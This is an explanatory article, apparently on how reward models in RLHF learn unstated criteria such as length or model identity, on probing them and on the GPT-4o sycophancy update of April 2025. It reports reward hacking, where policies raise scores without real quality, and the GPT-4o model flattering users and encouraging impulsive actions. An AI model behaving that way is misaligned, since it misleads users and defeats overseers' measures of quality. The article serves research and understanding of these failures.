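# Whether reward models learn evaluation principles implicitly, and when stating the principles helps alignment

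## What a reward model does and where principles can enter

A reward model is a program, usually itself a language model, that scores the answers of another language model. During training, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores are based on human choices between answers, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers turned to it because nobody can define helpfulness or honesty in code, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning.

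A labeller marks one answer as better than another, usually without giving a reason, and the reward model learns only from that choice. It may learn standards such as accuracy and completeness, or it may learn something that tends to accompany them, such as length. Developers can also state a general standard in words, such as "prefer the more accurate answer". This is called a principle, and developers can introduce one at several points in the training process.

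### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early system whose outline many later ones share. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and such pairs make up the preference data. OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters to predict the preferred answer in each pair, then used its scores to train the policy on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

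The labels were noisy, however, as the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Replacing the labellers with a language model saves money, but as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the reward model then approximates another model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

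Training the policy on the scores alone would be risky, because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers and its scores may mean little outside that range. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity to maximize, averaged over the training prompts x, as

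average reward r(x, y) over the policy's answers y − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the starting model. The number λ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. With λ at zero, only the scores guide the policy, and with a very large λ, the policy hardly changes.

Several algorithms can do the maximizing. OpenAI used PPO (proximal policy optimization) for InstructGPT, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is common in recent work. In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to one prompt, and the reward model scores each. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and usually divides by the spread of the scores. It then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answers with a positive result and lowers it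 in the others. The GRPO formula in *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also contains the KL penalty and a cap on how much credit any one update can gain by changing a token's probability.

### Three kinds of grader

The oldest design in wide use is the scalar reward model. It takes a prompt and one answer, joined into a single text with no evaluation criteria, and returns one number. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A language model processes the text and produces a list of activations, h, at the final token. A linear layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so the reward is r = h · W. Training adjusts the network and the weights W until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones, usually with the Bradley–Terry loss, which treats the gap between two scores as the log odds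 that a labeller would prefer the first answer.

Huo and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a question about the function of mitochondria. One answer calls mitochondria the powerhouses of the cell and explains in a single sentence that they generate energy through cellular respiration. The other is longer and more technical but wrongly describes mitochondria as translating messenger RNA into proteins, which is mainly the work of ribosomes. A scalar model called RM-Mistral-7B gave the short answer 1.23 and the long one −0.92. Read as log odds, the gap of 2.15 corresponds to a predicted probability of about 90% that a labeller would choose the short answer.

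The ranking is right, but the winner is both more accurate and shorter, so a reward model could produce this ranking either by checking the biology or simply by penalizing long answers. If both answers appeared in the same GRPO group, training would reinforce the shorter one's accuracy, brevity and stock metaphor together.

A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score or a verdict. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one that takes a prompt and two answers. It lists criteria for that comparison, decides for each criterion whether the first answer wins, the second wins or they tie, and then gives an overall preference. For the mitochondria pair, such a model could list accuracy and concision and award both to the short answer. These written reasons need not be the cause of the verdict, even though they look like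 the missing explanation. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model mainly for correct final preferences, its accuracy on final preferences rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but its accuracy on individual criteria, measured against references derived from human feedback, fell from 58.62% to 54.28%.

The remaining kind, the judge, is a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers, with no training on preferences. The developer can include detailed criteria in the prompt or leave them out. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) traces the practice to work that asked GPT-4 to score single answers or compare pairs, and to AlpacaFarm, a simulator that used such judgments in place of human feedback. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), however, counts judges as generative reward models because both give scores as text. The distinction between judges and trained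 graders matters here because a trained grader also learns whatever standards its preference data contained, in addition to any the developer states.

The usual benchmark for all three is RewardBench, a public test of how often a grader ranks the better of two answers higher, with sections on chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Chen and colleagues also used RM-Bench, which tests whether a grader judges answers by their content when style favors the worse one. The scores below come from their comparison.

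| Grader | What it receives | What it returns | Example | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Prompt and one answer | One number | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 67.3% |
| Generative reward model | Prompt and one or more answers, sometimes with criteria | Written assessment, then a score or verdict | STEP-GRM-Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 75.7% |
| Judge | Prompt, one or more answers and the developer's instructions | Score or verdict, often with reasons | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 86.7% | 72.5% |

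The scalar model ranks first on RewardBench and last on RM-Bench. Reliance on style would explain part of that drop, but the model is weakest on RM-Bench in mathematics and code, where it may miss the errors. Comparing three models of different sizes and dates is also not enough to show which kind of grader is better, and the GPT-4o version is long out of date.

### Four places to write a principle

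Principles can first enter through the labeller's instructions. OpenAI gave its contractors written guidance, and in an excerpt from the version for final evaluations it asks for answers that are helpful, truthful and harmless, and warns against overly long or rambling ones. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model received only the rankings, not the guidance. With an AI labeller, the principles go into that model's prompt, sometimes as a constitution, a fixed list that applies to every prompt, and a conventional reward model again receives only the choices. In the mitochondria case, "prefer the accurate answer" and "prefer the short answer" produce the same label, so a reward model can't infer from that label which instruction the labeller followed.

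A developer can instead state the principle in the reward model's input. Yu and colleagues trained a generative reward model that takes a principle, a prompt and a set of answers, and scores each answer by how well it meets the principle. They did this because standards differ between uses. A customer service chatbot, for example, may need to be brief, while a research assistant needs to give detail. A conventional reward model has one blend of standards fixed in its weights, and changing the blend usually means collecting new preference data and training again. A model that follows the stated principle should rank the same answers differently when the principle changes. Under a principle that rewards technical detail and ignores accuracy, it should rank the wrong answer about mitochondria first.

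A rubric gives the judge principles as a list of criteria, often with weights and often specific to one prompt. For the mitochondria question, it might give five points for stating that mitochondria supply the cell with energy, take away five for saying they do the work of ribosomes, and give one for staying under 50 words. A judge that checks criteria one by one is called a verifier. Its verdicts add up to a score, and a developer can inspect each part. This case has no sharp boundary with the previous one, since a principle in a reward model's input and a rubric in a judge's prompt are both text that the grader processes along with the answers. The two cases usually differ in how specific the text is and whether anyone trained the grader to apply it.

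Finally, the principle can go into the policy's own prompt, where it affects the answer as it is generated. Yu and colleagues built test material this way by putting a principle in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, and asking ten language models for answers that followed it. The effect can depend on earlier training. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were instructed to be respectful. A principle in the prompt can work without any reward model. It can also be combined with training on scores, but the policy and the grader may then be given different texts.

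### Readable, score-moving and trainable

Saying that a reward model "has learned" accuracy can mean that a response's accuracy can be read from the model's activations, that accuracy affects the score, or that a policy trained on the score becomes more accurate. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others.

Researchers test readability by freezing the reward model and training a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the activations h whether an answer is, say, correct or verbose. Huo and colleagues built a benchmark of such tests for six properties. If a probe succeeds, h contains the information. But the score depends on h only through the weights W, so a probe can predict verbosity perfectly even though verbosity has no effect on the score, if the direction that encodes verbosity in h is at right angles to W.

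The direct way to test whether a property affects the score is to change that property and keep the rest fixed. One could pad the correct mitochondria answer with true but superfluous detail and see whether its score of 1.23 falls, then replace its claim about energy with a false one of the same length. Huo and colleagues measure what they call reliance with a method that takes less work. They group the activations of labelled answers into clusters and treat a new answer's closeness to, for example, the harmlessness clusters as a sign that its reward depends on harmlessness. But this closeness is also computed from h, without W, so it can suggest which properties matter to a score but cannot demonstrate it.

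Finding out what the policy gains requires a training run. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, from two base models and five amounts of preference data between 50,000 and 400,000 examples, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For every property, the correlation between the probe's accuracy on the reward model and the trained policy's win rate on that property was above 0.8. This is encouraging, but more data could have improved both numbers independently, which is hard to rule out with only ten closely related reward models.

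Razin and colleagues explain why a policy may learn little even from a reward model that ranks answers correctly. Accuracy on a test such as RewardBench depends only on which answer scores higher, but the training algorithm depends on the size of the differences. They prove that the time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward has a lower bound that grows as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, the spread of scores among answers the policy is likely to write. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound rises tenfold. In a simplified setting, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve true quality arbitrarily slowly compared with one that gets almost every ranking wrong. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. A reward model that works well for one policy can also work poorly for another. For example,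 if a policy never makes the ribosome error, a grader that penalizes it severely has no effect on that point, because every answer in the group earns the same credit for it.

### When the score rises and quality does not

A policy can also quickly learn to raise its measured reward while the quality that reward stands for stalls or falls, which is called reward hacking. If RM-Mistral-7B did favour the short mitochondria answer because it was short, a policy trained on its scores could score higher by cutting explanations until they were useless. Wang and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They argue that high scores go with real quality early in training, but that optimization then pushes the policy towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features can dominate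 the score. Their examples include excessive length and sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user at the expense of truth.

Formal definitions of reward hacking differ on how bad the outcome has to be. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as hacking only if it does worse than a base policy on the true reward, so a policy whose quality merely stalled would not qualify. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term more broadly and includes under-investment in qualities that nobody measures. The broader sense suits written principles, since a rubric that checks five facts can leave clarity unrewarded without making any answer worse than before.

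Leaving hard-to-measure terms out of the standard and keeping a few safe ones does not remove the danger of reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a substitute reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that, across all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant and so expresses no preference. Useful unhackable pairs exist when the set of possible policies is finite, so safety depends on which policies training can reach as well as on the reward.

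## How preference labels teach unstated criteria

Most scalar reward models train on a loss function that uses the scores of two answers and a record of which one the labeller chose, with no term for accuracy, completeness or honesty. Any standards the model applies must therefore come from patterns in those choices or from what the underlying language model learned before training on the labels.

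### The Bradley–Terry loss

For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the Bradley–Terry loss is

loss = −ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into p, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers y⁺. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The loss is close to zero when p is close to 1, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the predictions depend only on differences, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them. A score of 1.23 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

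To see what the loss teaches, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each feature f is some property of the answer. (The final layer of a scalar reward model has this form, with the activations as features.) One training step on one pair then changes each weight by

change in wₖ = η · (1 − p) · ( fₖ(y⁺) − fₖ(y⁻) ),

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the steps. The difference in brackets is positive for any feature that is stronger in the preferred answer. Whether that feature caused the labeller's choice or only accompanied it makes no difference to the update.

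The factor 1 − p is large when the model gets a pair wrong and almost zero when it is confident and right. Once one feature predicts most of the labels well, the remaining updates are therefore small, and another feature that predicts the same labels gains little weight. If a model learns early to reward length, for example, later updates may do little to make it reward factual accuracy.

### Accuracy or length?

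In a hypothetical preference dataset, every pair contains an accurate long answer and an inaccurate short one, and labellers choose the accurate long answer 88% of the time. Each answer scores 1 or 0 for accuracy and 1 or 0 for length, so the reward gap between the two answers is the accuracy weight plus the length weight. In 88% of pairs the update raises both weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is now the predicted chance that the accurate long answer wins. In the other 12% it lowers them in proportion to p. The average push is 0.88(1 − p) − 0.12p, or 0.88 − p, so the weights settle when p reaches 0.88, which happens when their sum is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

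The data determine nothing beyond this sum. Many pairs of weights satisfy it, and they disagree about answers that the labellers never compared:

| Accuracy weight | Length weight | Accurate long answer beats inaccurate short one | Accurate short answer beats inaccurate long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three models have the same loss and would score the same on a held-out test set of similar pairs. Even a million more such pairs would not distinguish them. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy can write accurate short answers and inaccurate long ones. If the reward model has a length weight of 2, the policy can increase its reward by writing longer answers, even if everything in them is wrong.

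More varied data can show which weights are correct. If the developer adds pairs of an accurate short answer and an inaccurate long one, and labellers choose the accurate answer 88% of the time, then the accuracy weight minus the length weight must also be about 2. Only the weights (2, 0) satisfy both conditions. If labellers instead split evenly on the new pairs, the weights are (1, 1), and length is part of what labellers want.

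Without such pairs, the final weights depend on where training starts. Both weights receive identical updates, so the difference between them never changes. Training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). If the reward model inherits a leaning towards length from the base model and starts from (0, 1), it ends at (0.5, 1.5). An accurate short answer then has only a 27% chance of beating an inaccurate long one.

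The way the base model represents a property matters too. Suppose its activations represent length three times as strongly as accuracy, so that a long answer counts as 3 instead of 1. Starting from zero, the length weight now grows three times as fast, and each unit of it has three times the effect. Length then supplies 1.8 of the gap and accuracy only 0.2, which leaves the accurate short answer with a 17% chance. These percentages are not forecasts, because real reward models have thousands of features and training usually adjusts the whole network. But experiments have found evidence that the data, the base model and the training method each influence what a reward model learns.

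### Which model wrote the answer

Preference data usually contain answers from a limited set of language models, some better than others. Anything distinctive about a good model's style then predicts the label, just as length does in the example. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined preferences between descriptions of emotions and found that a simple classifier based on word frequencies identified which system wrote a description 99.5% of the time, against 14.3% by chance. In predicting the preferred description, a classifier given only the identities of the two systems scored 65.5, while one given only the descriptions' lengths scored 56.1. *IsoVRBench* (2026) found the same problem in existing video benchmarks, where the identities of the two video generators alone predicted between 74.1% and 78.2% of human preferences. On each benchmark, this was more accurate than VideoReward, a trained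 reward model that processes the clips.

These results show that a shortcut is available, but a reward model might still not take it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for signs that reward models do. They trained the same kind of reward model, built on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, on 25 overlapping subsets of a preference dataset. Each pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was absent from five. For every pair they calculated

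memorization = average p when the pair is in the training data − average p when it is not,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the human's actual choice. A high value means that the model gets the pair right only after seeing it, which suggests that the pair goes against the general rules the model has learned. The researchers then checked which of 84 annotated features, along with facts about the users and the answers, went with high memorization.

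In PRISM, one of the datasets, about 1,400 people chose between answers from 21 language models. The identity of the model that wrote an answer was among the strongest predictors. When a usually popular model lost a comparison, the reward models did much worse on the pair if they had not trained on it. Their ranking of the 21 models also correlated with the human ranking, so the shortcut of favoring popular models works well on ordinary tests but fails when a weaker model gives the better answer.

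In the other dataset, Community Alignment, a single language model wrote all the answers, so reward models could not use the writer's identity to predict which answer a user chose. The reward models were poor at predicting the choices of users with at most a secondary education unless they had trained on those users' choices. These users did not differ from the rest in their English or their topics, but nearly all of them came from a second recruitment wave aimed at less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues treat this as memorization of how the dataset was built. It could also mean that these users wanted different things from an answer than other users did, in which case the models missed a real preference held by a minority of the sample.

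The reward models overgeneralized from length and compliance, favoring answers that were longer, more complex, or did what the user asked. They had to memorize the exceptions, such as preferred answers that were refusals or, in PRISM, only one word long. This resembles a model that gives length a positive weight and stores the counterexamples individually. Such a model can have a low training loss and still rely on length to judge unfamiliar pairs.

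It is uncertain how far these findings extend to the reward models that large developers use. Repeating the work with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results, but that model is still small. To study memorization, the researchers also trained for three passes through the data, although performance on held-out pairs was best after one. A developer who stopped earlier would probably see less memorization. The features explained only 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment. These are associations, as Verhoeven and colleagues note, and the study did not include a test that changed the author's style while keeping the content fixed.

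One remedy is to mix the sources of the answers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) analyses this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If the preferred answers always come from one model and the rejected answers from another, the average difference in any stylistic habit is constant, and every pair reinforces it. If the developer draws both from a pool of models, the difference varies from pair to pair, and no single habit consistently matches the label. The developer has to mix sources within each subject area. If one model supplies all the preferred mathematics answers and another supplies all the preferred code, each subject still has its own shortcut, even though the dataset as a whole looks varied. Pooling also doesn't remove habits that better models share. The authorship effect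 persisted in PRISM, which had 21 models in its pool.

### Rewards that ignore the question

A reward model should judge how well an answer responds to its prompt. But each training pair compares two answers to the same prompt, and those two answers rarely appear together under another prompt. A model could therefore lower its loss by learning which answers tend to be preferred regardless of the prompt.

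Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested this on QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that did well on benchmarks. They took pairs of answers from two of its training datasets, replaced each prompt with randomly chosen ones, and measured the gap between the two answers' scores again. In the earlier mitochondria example, this would be like changing the question to one about baking bread. Both answers would then be useless, so a model that gave much weight to relevance should score them similarly. In the experiment, the gaps stayed centred on their original values.

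Mao and colleagues split the gap into a part that depends on the prompt and a prompt-free part. They estimate the prompt-free part as the number s that makes the average of σ(gap − s) over many prompts equal to one half, giving more weight to prompts that could plausibly have produced the two answers. Averaging the gap itself would be simpler, but one extreme case can distort that average. Suppose the first answer leads by 10 points under one prompt and trails by 1 point under nine others. The average gap is +0.1, which favours the first answer even though it loses under nine of the ten prompts. With equal weights, s is about −0.78, which correctly favours the second answer. They then use the prompt-free gaps to decide which pairs to prioritize in training, and report better generalization and better-aligned policies.

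It isn't always a fault if a large part of the reward doesn't depend on the prompt. A false claim about ribosomes is false whatever the question, and clear writing is usually welcome. Swapping prompts can reveal that a reward model neglects relevance, but it can't show whether the model rewards truth or length, since an answer's truth and length don't change with the question.

### Values inherited from the base model

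Preference data also barely cover many comparisons. Few labelled pairs bear on whether freedom matters more than love, for example, so a reward model's scores on such a question may depend largely on the pretrained model it was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using ten leading open reward models, all built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared the scores using established psychological word lists for agency (success, skills, capability) and communion (love, friends, relationships).

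Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, so a tendency to score certain words higher whatever the question can't explain it. The difference was moderate (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Among their ten highest-scoring words, the Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words on average (3.67 against 2.33), while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

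Different developers had trained these models on different data, which could have caused the gap, so Christian and colleagues checked the underlying language models. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to the same words, in both their pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two instruction-tuned models, using identical settings, Bradley–Terry loss and preference data. With a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then persisted.

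Training on more data, about 100,000 pairs from another dataset, removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. But reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after that many pairs. A large gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs with a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. That method may also have preserved the inherited values, though no experiment isolated its effect. The main limitation is the use of one-word answers. A leaning towards "freedom" may have little influence on the score of a long answer about mitochondria, and there is only preliminary evidence that the pattern extends to longer answers.

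### How the score is computed

Two reward models can share a base model, data and loss and still learn different rules. DPO does without the scalar reward model's linear layer, or head, and takes the score from the policy's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from and β is a constant. An answer scores highly if training has made it more probable. Researchers call this an implicit reward model, where "implicit" refers to the missing layer and not to unstated criteria.

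Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, explain why the two designs generalize differently. With a linear head and fixed activations h, one training step changes the score of a new answer y in proportion to

h(y) · ( h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) ).

The new answer's score rises if its activations are more like those of the preferred answer than those of the rejected one. Activations reflect meaning to a considerable extent, so the score of a paraphrase of the preferred answer usually rises too. In the implicit model, the update also depends on the exact tokens. Training on "mitochondria generate energy" raises the probability of "generate" after "mitochondria", and since probabilities must add up to one, alternatives such as "produce" can become less likely. A correct paraphrase may then score lower than before.

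A small experiment shows how severe this can be. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree, using four hand-written versions of each. Both kinds ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the models with a linear head were still perfect, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far below chance. Training had therefore made the implicit models prefer the paraphrased answers that disagreed.

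The gap was smaller with realistic data. The researchers trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, both with a linear head and without one. On new examples from the same dataset, average accuracy was 75.2% with the head and 64.6% without it. On paraphrased or translated answers, it was 66.5% with the head and 60.2% without it. But on mathematics and code, which were far from the training data, the implicit models, which have no linear head, did better, with 72.0% against 62.1%. A model with a linear head is therefore more accurate on new wording, but it has no general advantage on new subjects.

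An implicit model can learn to judge answers without learning to generate them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the task of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is much easier to check than to solve. The implicit model recognized correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs but could not produce any. This is evidence against a competing explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them.

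Developers can also change the training procedure to discourage shortcuts. *DynaCF* (2026) notes that the same preference pair can be harmless at one stage of training and teach a shortcut at another, depending on what the reward model currently relies on. The method alters the surface of an answer without changing its meaning, measures how much the gap between the two answers' scores changes, and adjusts the pair's weight in training accordingly. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require the developer to name the shortcut in advance. On mathematical reasoning, its reward varied less with answer length (0.03 on the paper's measure) than the rewards of two methods that target length directly (0.09 and 0.12). Removing the length shortcut doesn't establish that the model has learned to check the mathematics, but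 probes for correctness and verbosity can help test whether it has.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy case

An unstated criterion affected ChatGPT users when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, that made the model markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

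The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and a rating doesn't record the reason for it. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

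For example, suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point under the primary signal and gains 2 points from user ratings. Training discourages flattery while the ratings have less than half the weight of the primary signal and encourages it once they have more, so changing the weights alone can reverse the policy's behaviour.

OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have contributed. So the case is good evidence that a combination of rewards can produce sycophancy nobody asked for, but weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings caused it.

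The usual checks missed the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in a comparison test seemed to like it. That test had much the same weakness as the ratings, because it also measured user approval. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the model because of the positive user results.

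The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Agreement with the Model Spec was one of the factors OpenAI considered when choosing rewards, but that did not prevent the failure. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its release process. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also commits the company to refining its training techniques and system prompts to explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy.

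## Finding the criteria inside a reward model

A scalar reward model computes its score from thousands of activations. If it has learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, those activations should contain some trace of the difference. Some researchers look for such traces in existing reward models, while others build new models whose score is a sum of parts that a person can inspect. Both groups then face the difficulty of showing that the property they found affects the score.

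### Linear probing

A linear probe takes h, the frozen reward model's activations at the final token, and predicts a label such as "correct" or "incorrect". If h contains d numbers and there are k possible labels, the probe is a table of d × k weights, W_c, and it computes

label probabilities = softmax(h · W_c).

Softmax turns k numbers into k probabilities that add up to one. Training on labelled answers changes only W_c, to make the right labels more probable. The researcher then measures accuracy on a separate set of answers.

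A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so high accuracy means that h contains the property in a simple form. A larger classifier might have computed the property itself. Low accuracy is harder to interpret because the property may be missing, h may contain it in a more complicated form, or the probe may need more training.

High accuracy also means little without a comparison. If 90% of the test answers use simple language, a probe that always predicts "simple" is right 90% of the time. If a probe is just as accurate on the underlying language model before any preference training, preference labels can't have taught the model the property. A probe for verbosity may detect only the length of the answer.

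### Six properties in 35 models

Huo and colleagues tested 35 models on their probing benchmark, MRMBench, which covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness answers come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with four levels of harm. The other five tests use HelpSteer, which rates every answer from 0 to 4 on each property. They trained each probe on 9,829 to 14,735 answers and tested it on about 1,000 others.

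The easy version of MRMBench merges the ratings into two labels. For correctness, ratings of 0 to 2 become "incorrect" and ratings of 3 and 4 become "correct". The hard version has three labels, so a 3 counts as partially correct and only a 4 as correct.

GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a reward model built on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, averages 79.6% on the easy version, compared with 75.2% for the Instruct model. The reward model scores 72.6% on correctness, and the Instruct model scores 69.4%. The gap is widest on harmlessness, where the reward model scores 90.9% and the Instruct model 80.4%. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models can capture human preferences effectively, although no model ranks high on all six properties.

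It is unclear how much of the difference comes from preference training. Huo and colleagues describe their baselines in the main text as models they had trained on preference data, but in an appendix note as models without such training. If the appendix is right, preference training added about 3 points on correctness to a model that already scored 69.4%, which would fit the earlier evidence that reward models inherit much from their base models. If the main text is right, the comparison is between two reward models with different training, so it can't show what preference data added.

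### The commonest label

A more serious problem is that many scores are identical. Eleven of the 35 models score exactly 90.9% on complexity, seven score exactly 82.2% on verbosity, and three score exactly 54.5% on harmlessness. Different models rarely make the same number of errors on 1,000 answers. The most likely explanation is that many of these probes predicted the same label for every answer, which would make each score that label's share of the test set.

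Huo and colleagues give label counts for the training data but not for the test data. The table compares those counts with the easy-version scores of two small reward models that seem to fit this explanation, and with the scores of the two 8-billion-parameter models.

| Property | Commonest label in training data | RM-Gemma-2B | hh_rlhf_rm_open_llama_3b | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B |
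|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Harmless, 53.1% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Helpfulness | Helpful, 58.2% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 71.1% |
| Correctness | Correct, 60.4% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 69.4% | 72.6% |
| Coherence | Coherent, 68.2% | 72.5% | 72.7% | 67.0% | 69.9% |
| Complexity | Basic, 86.6% | 90.9% | 91.1% | 89.1% | 91.1% |
| Verbosity | Succinct, 75.2% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 79.1% | 82.2% |
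| Average | | 74.4% | 74.5% | 75.2% | 79.6% |

The results on the hard version strengthen the suspicion. RM-Gemma-2B again scores 71.7% on helpfulness, and the label "helpful" covers the same ratings in both versions. Its two harmlessness scores, 54.5% and 45.5%, add up to 100%, as they would if the probe always predicted "harmful" in one version and "harmless" in the other. In the easy version, the row for another model, UltraRM-13B, has almost the same six numbers as RM-Gemma-2B's but under different headings, perhaps because of a copying error.

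If RM-Gemma-2B's scores are label shares, only harmlessness favors the larger reward model, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B. On the other five properties, the larger model averages 77.4%, a point below RM-Gemma-2B. Only two of the 35 models exceed 74.5% on correctness, and the better of them, URM-LLaMA-3-8B, reaches 77.2%. The rise from 69.4% to 72.6% may then mean only that the second probe predicted "correct" more often. RM-Mistral-7B, the model that scored the mitochondria answers, also gets exactly 74.5%, so its result is no evidence that correctness can be read from its activations.

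This doesn't show that the models lack the information. Huo and colleagues trained each probe for one pass through its data in batches of 128, which is only about 100 updates, and a probe trained so little may well predict the same label every time. On the hard version, URM-LLaMA-3-8B scores 52.3% on correctness and GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B 51.5%, while three other models score about 47%, which may be the share of the most common label. The stronger reward models therefore seem to contain some readable information about correctness, perhaps enough to raise accuracy by five points on this test. Averaging the accuracy on correct answers with the accuracy on incorrect ones would make the results easier to interpret, because with two labels, a probe that always predicts the same one would get only 50%.

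### Do better probes mean better policies?

MRMBench may still be useful for choosing a reward model. In the earlier experiment with ten reward models, average accuracy on MRMBench had a correlation of 0.89 with the trained policy's overall win rate, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench. Huo and colleagues mostly used a language model to judge the policies, but the correlation remained strong when people compared answers to 200 prompts for coherence, complexity and verbosity.

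The correlations for single properties are weaker evidence about any one criterion, because more preference data may have improved the whole reward model. The evidence would be stronger if the correctness probe predicted gains in correctness better than the harmlessness probe did.

### Why distance does not prove reliance

Even a perfect probe leaves open whether the score depends on the property. Huo and colleagues address this with the clustering method mentioned earlier, which they call inference-time probing. They measure how far a new answer's activations lie from the centre, c, of each labelled cluster:

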